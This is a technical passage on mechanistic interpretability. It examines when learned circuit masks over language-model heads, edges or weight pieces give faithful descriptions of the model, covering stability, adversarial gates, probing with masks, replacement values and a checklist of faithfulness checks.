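Taking the intersection of the masks or keeping the components chosen by a majority of runs can fail when components are interchangeable. If half the runs keep head A and half keep head B, the intersection contains neither head and can't do the task. A majority rule usually keeps whichever of the two more runs chose. With three interchangeable heads, though, each appears in about a third of the runs, and in 20 runs there is an 89% chance that none reaches a majority. The combined circuit should therefore get the same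 held-out test as any other, since it can be unfaithful even if every individual mask is faithful.

Selection frequencies are more useful when a researcher reports them in full. A head that appears in 95% of runs is hard to replace, while one that appears in 2% was probably selected by chance. For heads in between, it helps to check which ones appear together. If every run contains either head A or head B but never both, the two are probably substitutes, and the circuit diagram should show them as alternatives.

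Varying the data as well as the seed can even provide a guarantee of stability. Suppose each run uses a random subset of the examples, with every example included independently with probability $q$. Changing one example in the full dataset affects a run only if the subset includes it, so the edge's selection frequency can change by at most $q$. For $r$ changed examples, the limit is

$$1 - (1-q)^r.$$

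With $q = 0.1$, an edge selected in 85% of runs would still be selected in more than 50% after any four examples change, because the frequency can fall by at most 34 percentage points. Researchers have to estimate the 85% from a finite number of runs and allow for sampling error. At 45 minutes each, 200 runs of Edge Pruning on GPT-2 Small would take 150 GPU-hours, and each run would use only a tenth of the data.

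The guarantee applies to the search procedure, not to the model's use of the edge. If ACDC always tests A before B, it will delete A and keep B on almost any dataset. B's inclusion in the circuit would then be almost perfectly stable, but reversing the order would make ACDC keep A instead.

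## Masks that match the output but misdescribe the model

A mask can be misleading even if the search returns it every time. The loss compares outputs, so it doesn't measure whether the masked network computes its output the same way as the full network.

### Half-open gates

With zero as the replacement value, a gate at 0.6 scales a component's output to 60%, a strength at which the component may never operate in the full network. Later layers are non-linear, so this can reverse the component's effect as well as weaken it. Suppose a head writes the value 1 in some direction, and two neurons that read this direction change the right answer's score by

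$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z - 0.6),$$

where $z$ is the value they receive and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. With the gate open, $z = 1$ and the score falls by 0.2. With the gate closed, nothing happens. With the gate at 0.6, the score rises by 0.6, the most it can. A mask trained to raise the score would stop there and make the head look helpful, although in the full model it does slight harm.

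Evaluating the rounded mask exposes this case, since the score falls once the gate is fully open. But rounding adds only one more setting of the gates to the test. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* makes a broader objection that also applies to binary masks. In an ordinary search the mask is itself the ablation, so training looks for one combination of replacements that happens to give a good output. The paper's alternative is for the learned values to set which ablations are permitted. Each component gets an importance $g_i$ between 0 and 1, and its gate is

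$$m_i = g_i + (1 - g_i)\, r_i, \qquad r_i \in [0, 1].$$

A component with $g_i = 1$ always stays fully open. If $g_i = 0$, the gate can take any value, and the output should stay the same for every combination of the $r_i$. An ordinary circuit evaluation checks only the combination in which every $r_i$ is 0. (When every $r_i$ is 1, the network is simply the full model.)

When two heads cancel each other, a mask that drops both can get a perfect score. Closing only one changes the output, so a stricter rule that tests this counts both as important. The rule doesn't help when two heads, A and B, copy the same name. If the circuit keeps A and a second copy does no harm, the output is the same whatever the value of B's gate, so the mask can still leave B out.

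### Testing many ablations at once

There are too many combinations of gates to test them all, so *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), an earlier paper from the same line of work, draws each gate at random between $g_i$ and 1. The 2026 paper adds adversarial gates, which it chooses by gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible.

Testing with random gates can miss large effects from the components a circuit leaves out. Suppose it leaves out 100 components, of which 50 each raise the right answer's score by 0.1 and 50 each lower it by 0.1. Opening or closing all of them has no net effect, and random gates typically move the score by about 0.3. Opening only the 50 that lower the score reduces it by 5.

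The researchers tried this on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, using small pieces of the weight matrices as components. About 10,000 of these pieces are in active use. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The table shows the results of searching for the pieces behind this prediction with three kinds of training.

| Gates on unimportant pieces during training | Pieces kept | Probability of "her" with the mask as the ablation | With random gates | With adversarial gates |
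|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by the mask itself | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| Random | 14 | – | – | Below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-piece circuit would pass many ordinary checks. It has two readable paths, one that carries the information that the subject is female and one that makes a pronoun more likely in response to the verb. It also works on "The lady lost", where it again gives "her" a probability of 0.895. But four steps of gradient ascent on the gates of the other pieces destroy the prediction.

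In a second example, a researcher who tested a circuit only by itself would conclude that the second layer's attention is irrelevant, although the model depends on it. After "< u , v", the model gives a closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing the second layer's attention output pieces at "v" from the full model lowers this to 0.015. Removing the same pieces from a 158-piece circuit leaves the probability near 1.000 when the circuit runs by itself, but with adversarial gates it falls to 0.021.

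These results come from a few prompts in one small model. The paper predicts that the masks in earlier work are very unlikely to survive adversarial gates, but its experiments use weight pieces instead of heads or edges. Its decomposition of the model also fails under stronger attacks. The KL divergence from the full model rises from 0.83 with 20 steps of gradient ascent to 25 with 160 steps.

It is also unclear how much robustness to demand, and the researchers say they have no fully satisfying answer. In the example with 100 small effects, a researcher would almost never close exactly the components that raise the score, so a circuit that leaves all 100 out may still be a good description. To limit attacks of this kind, the researchers use the same adversarial gates on every example in a batch, so the attack has to exploit a fault that many examples share.

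The test adapts easily to masks over heads or edges. The researcher fixes the circuit's gates at 1, starts all the others at random values, and takes a few steps of gradient ascent on the task loss. A circuit that passes should also combine well with others, because adding components it left out changes little. The string-editing circuits of Mondorf and colleagues don't fully combine this way, since adding the "reverse" circuit to the "repeat" circuit made it worse at plain copying.

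### Learning by choosing what to keep

Mask training can also make a network do something it didn't do before. Cao and colleagues studied this problem in probing, which tests whether a network has captured a property such as each word's part of speech. The usual probe is a small MLP trained on the network's frozen internal vectors. If the MLP predicts the property well, it may have learned the task itself instead of using what the network had already captured.

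They proposed a mask as a probe with less room to learn. With BERT's weights frozen, they trained hard concrete gates and a simple classifier on top. The sparsity penalty was off for the first quarter of training, rose over the next half and then stayed constant. They compared this probe with a one-hidden-layer MLP that had the same kind of classifier on top. They also ran both probes on BERT with its encoder weights randomly reset, and again with its word embeddings reset too. A good probe should score high on the trained model and low on the two reset versions.

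| Task | Probe | Trained BERT | Encoder reset | Encoder and embeddings reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Neuron mask | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| Parts of speech | MLP | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| Grammatical structure | Neuron mask | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| Grammatical structure | MLP | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| Names of people and places | Neuron mask | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
| Names of people and places | MLP | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |

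On trained BERT, the mask scored higher than the MLP on all three tasks. Cao and colleagues also report that it scored lower on the random networks, but it did so in only three of the six comparisons, and only one of those differences is large. The evidence for the mask is stronger if we compare each score with its own control. Resetting the encoder lowered the mask's score more than the MLP's on every task, for example by 32.6 points compared with 22.6 on grammatical structure.

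In a control with a random encoder, the mask still got 87.5% of the parts of speech right, probably because the word embeddings already hold much of that information. Without this comparison, the 93.4% on trained BERT would be easy to misread.

Cao and colleagues also measured each probe's size in bits, counting one bit per gate and 1 to 32 per MLP parameter. A mask over BERT's neurons takes 55,296 bits, while one over whole weight matrices takes only 72. The 72-bit mask still performed well on parts of speech and grammatical structure, whereas the MLP's performance dropped sharply at around 20,000 bits. This count excludes the classifier on top, which may account for much of the performance when the mask is so small.

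The location of the remaining weights provided another control. In trained BERT, the weights kept for parts of speech were concentrated in the lowest layers, those for grammatical structure were higher, and those for names were higher still. Tenney and colleagues had found the same order in 2019 using classifiers. With a random encoder, the remaining weights were spread evenly over the layers, so the order comes from BERT's training, not from the search.

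By then, work on untrained networks had shown that a mask can produce useful computation just by selecting which random weights to keep. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, cite Zhou and colleagues (2019) and Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) as evidence that such computation needn't be stored in trained weights.

A toy network trained by Bebchuk and Shavit shows that a mask can carry a lot of information about a task. The network learned to detect whether all four inputs in any of several groups were active, with an accuracy of 0.978. Bebchuk and Shavit then kept the quarter of the weights that were largest after training, deleted the rest, and reset the kept weights to their random starting values. Before any retraining, this network had an accuracy of 0.856, compared with 0.725 when the same mask was used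 with the trained values. Each neuron's response to an input depends on the product of two weight matrices. In the reset network, deleting the other weights had created many new patterns of positive and negative values in this product, of the kind that the task needs. The mask came from ranking trained weights, not from gates, and these figures describe a single run.

Counting the possible masks gives a rough idea of the risk that a circuit mask memorises its training set. Choosing ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small takes about 49 bits, while choosing 320 of its 32,491 edges takes about 2,590. The answers to 200 training examples, with two possible answers each, contain at most 200 bits. There are far too few ten-head masks for one to be likely to match 200 random answers, but more than enough 320-edge masks. A perfect training score for an edge mask therefore proves little, and only held-out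 examples can show whether the mask has memorised the training set.

### Circuits that outperform the model

In the "princess" example, the 150-piece circuit gives "her" a probability of 1.000, far above the model's own 0.586. The researchers trained the mask to maximize the likelihood of "her", so the loss keeps falling as the probability rises, even above the model's own value.

A likelihood loss on the right answer favors deleting any component that opposes that answer. Suppose some heads raise the right answer's logit by 2 relative to the only alternative, and others lower it by 1.6. The model then gives the right answer a probability of 0.60. Without the opposing heads, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls from 0.51 to 0.13, so training would delete those heads even with no sparsity penalty. If the loss were instead the KL divergence from the full model, deleting them would raise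 it from 0 to 0.26, so training would favor deletion only if it reduced the sparsity penalty by more than 0.26.

A circuit that outperforms the model can be useful, as when deleting heads lowered GPT-2-XL's perplexity, but it doesn't explain the model's output because it omits components that help determine that output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* treats the near-perfect scores of its smallest circuits as further evidence that they are unfaithful. But the 150-piece circuit scores even higher when run by itself, so the smallest circuits' scores probably reflect the choice of loss more than the lack of adversarial training.

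Minimising KL divergence can also remove heads that the model uses, if their effects cancel. Suppose two heads each raise the right answer's logit by 1 and a third lowers it by 1. Keeping just one of the helpful heads gives exactly the model's output, so the divergence is zero and the sparsity penalty pushes the mask to delete the other two. Reopening only the gate on the opposing head would change the output and reveal the omission. Adversarial gates are meant to find changes like this.

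Researchers can check for this kind of distortion by comparing the circuit with the model on each example, including those the model gets wrong. A circuit that gets many of those examples right must lack whatever caused the model's mistakes.

### Examples and replacement values

A mask describes the model only on examples like those used in training. If the recipient is always the first name in the training sentences, a mask can keep heads that pick the first name and drop those that notice which name is repeated. Direct experiments on masks fitted to a single sentence template are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from CodeLlama-13B, where the circuit trained on prompts with an instruction did clearly worse on prompts with worked examples than the circuit trained on those. In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for difficult inputs and found some on which published circuits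 diverge from the full model, according to *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*

The replacement value matters even when the examples stay the same. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders reported in 2024 that the choice of ablation changes faithfulness scores. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* examines whether that choice also changes which circuit looks better.

Despite its title, the study doesn't count how often a search recovers the true mechanism. It takes two circuits of the same size and asks whether the faithfulness score prefers the worse one. The score is the KL divergence on 100 prompts, with the rest of the network replaced by activations from other prompts, by means or by zeros. The better circuit is the one whose answers on 100 new prompts more often match the full model's, mistakes included. This second test always uses activations from other prompts. (For year completion, the test counts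 valid years instead of matching answers.)

The researchers used four language tasks with hand-made circuits, and ten small transformers from InterpBench, a benchmark of models built to contain known circuits. To test the score separately from the search, they first made circuits by swapping components in and out of the known ones. With activations from other prompts as replacements, the score ranked the worse of two edited circuits higher in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on the language tasks, and in 0.7% to 16.3% on the other models. With zeros, the error rate for year completion rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, which is worse than chance, and the circuits wrongly ranked higher were on average 25.5 points less accurate. Zeros did better than means when the hand-made IOI circuit was compared with an edited version. The score ranked the wrong circuit higher in 3.9% of those pairs with zeros and 33.9% with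 means.

The researchers then ran four search methods 30 times each on every task. One of the methods learned a mask over edges, or over whole heads for one task. The table covers the four language tasks. Each entry gives the share of pairs in which the worse circuit got the better score, followed by the average accuracy lost in those pairs.

| Search method | Other prompts' activations | Means | Zeros |
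|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8 points) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Learned mask | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

When activations from other prompts replaced those of the masked-out components, the score ranked learned masks more reliably than it ranked circuits from any other method. With zeros instead, its mistakes were worse for learned masks than for any other method's circuits.

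Many of the errors are small. In the experiment with edited circuits, when activations from other prompts were used as replacements, half of the errors on language tasks led to a loss of one point or less, and only 12% led to a loss of five points or more. With 100 prompts in each set, some of the errors are probably due to chance. The second test also favours scores that use the same kind of replacement. The two replacement values would still give different results for which circuit is better, sometimes by a wide margin, even if someone who prefers zeros objected that the test is wrong and the score is right.

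The models with known mechanisms show this problem more directly. In five of the ten, the learned masks matched the model's answers more often on average than the known mechanism did, and the EAP-IG circuits did so in nine. So a circuit can match the output better than the true mechanism at the same size. The size limit made this easier because it counted every outgoing edge of the mechanism's components. In one model, the edges the benchmark lists amount to 30, but the limit was 587, which left plenty of room for alternatives.

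The learned masks did badly on only one task, completing acronyms, where they matched the model on 33% of answers, compared with 83% to 86% for the other methods. Training stopped after at most 300 updates, a tenth of Edge Pruning's usual run, so those masks may not have converged.

The researchers attribute the wrong rankings to the replaced signals, which change the inputs to the components that remain. Normalisation can cause this, because transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer. If a component writes a vector of length 1 at right angles to a remainder of length 7, replacing the remainder with zeros makes the component's vector about seven times larger after rescaling. To test their explanation, the researchers took 100 wrongly ranked pairs and restored some of the replaced signals to their values in the full model. For 96 pairs, at least one restoration corrected the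 ranking on both sets of prompts, and for 60, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. The 96 is less surprising because they tried up to 50 restorations per pair, but the replaced signals clearly contribute to the errors.

### Checks for a trained mask

| Check | How to run it | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples | Use new examples, some with different wording | Performance drops, especially on the new wording |
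| Rounded mask | Run exactly the components or edges selected | The loss is much higher than with the soft mask |
| Random masks | Draw many masks with the same number of components in each layer | Some do nearly as well as the learned mask |
| Random network | Repeat the search on a copy with reset weights but the original embeddings | The task loss falls nearly as far |
| Comparison with the model | Compare answers and probabilities on each example | The circuit corrects the model's mistakes |
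| Other replacement values | Run the same mask with means, zeros and other prompts' activations | A different circuit looks best |
| Gates outside the circuit | Set them at random, then by gradient ascent | The output changes substantially |
| Known-answer model | Repeat the search on a model with a known circuit | The mask omits necessary parts or adds useless ones |

Only the checks that use the random network and the known-answer model require training another mask. The other checks use the existing mask and need only forward passes, except for the adversarial gates, which also need a few backward passes.

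Almost any successfully trained mask should beat random masks, so this is an easy test. A circuit of the same size chosen by attribution scores is a harder comparison and takes little more compute. The random-network check has to use the same settings and number of updates as the original search, since a shorter run would understate the mask's ability to learn the task by itself.

The only direct way to test whether a mask finds the right mechanism is to use a model whose mechanism is already known. Edge Pruning has passed this test on transformers compiled from short programs, but those models lack the backup heads and overlapping computations of a trained language model. InterpBench's models are a harder test, provided the researcher compares the selected edges with the known circuit, since a mask can match the model's answers without selecting the right edges.
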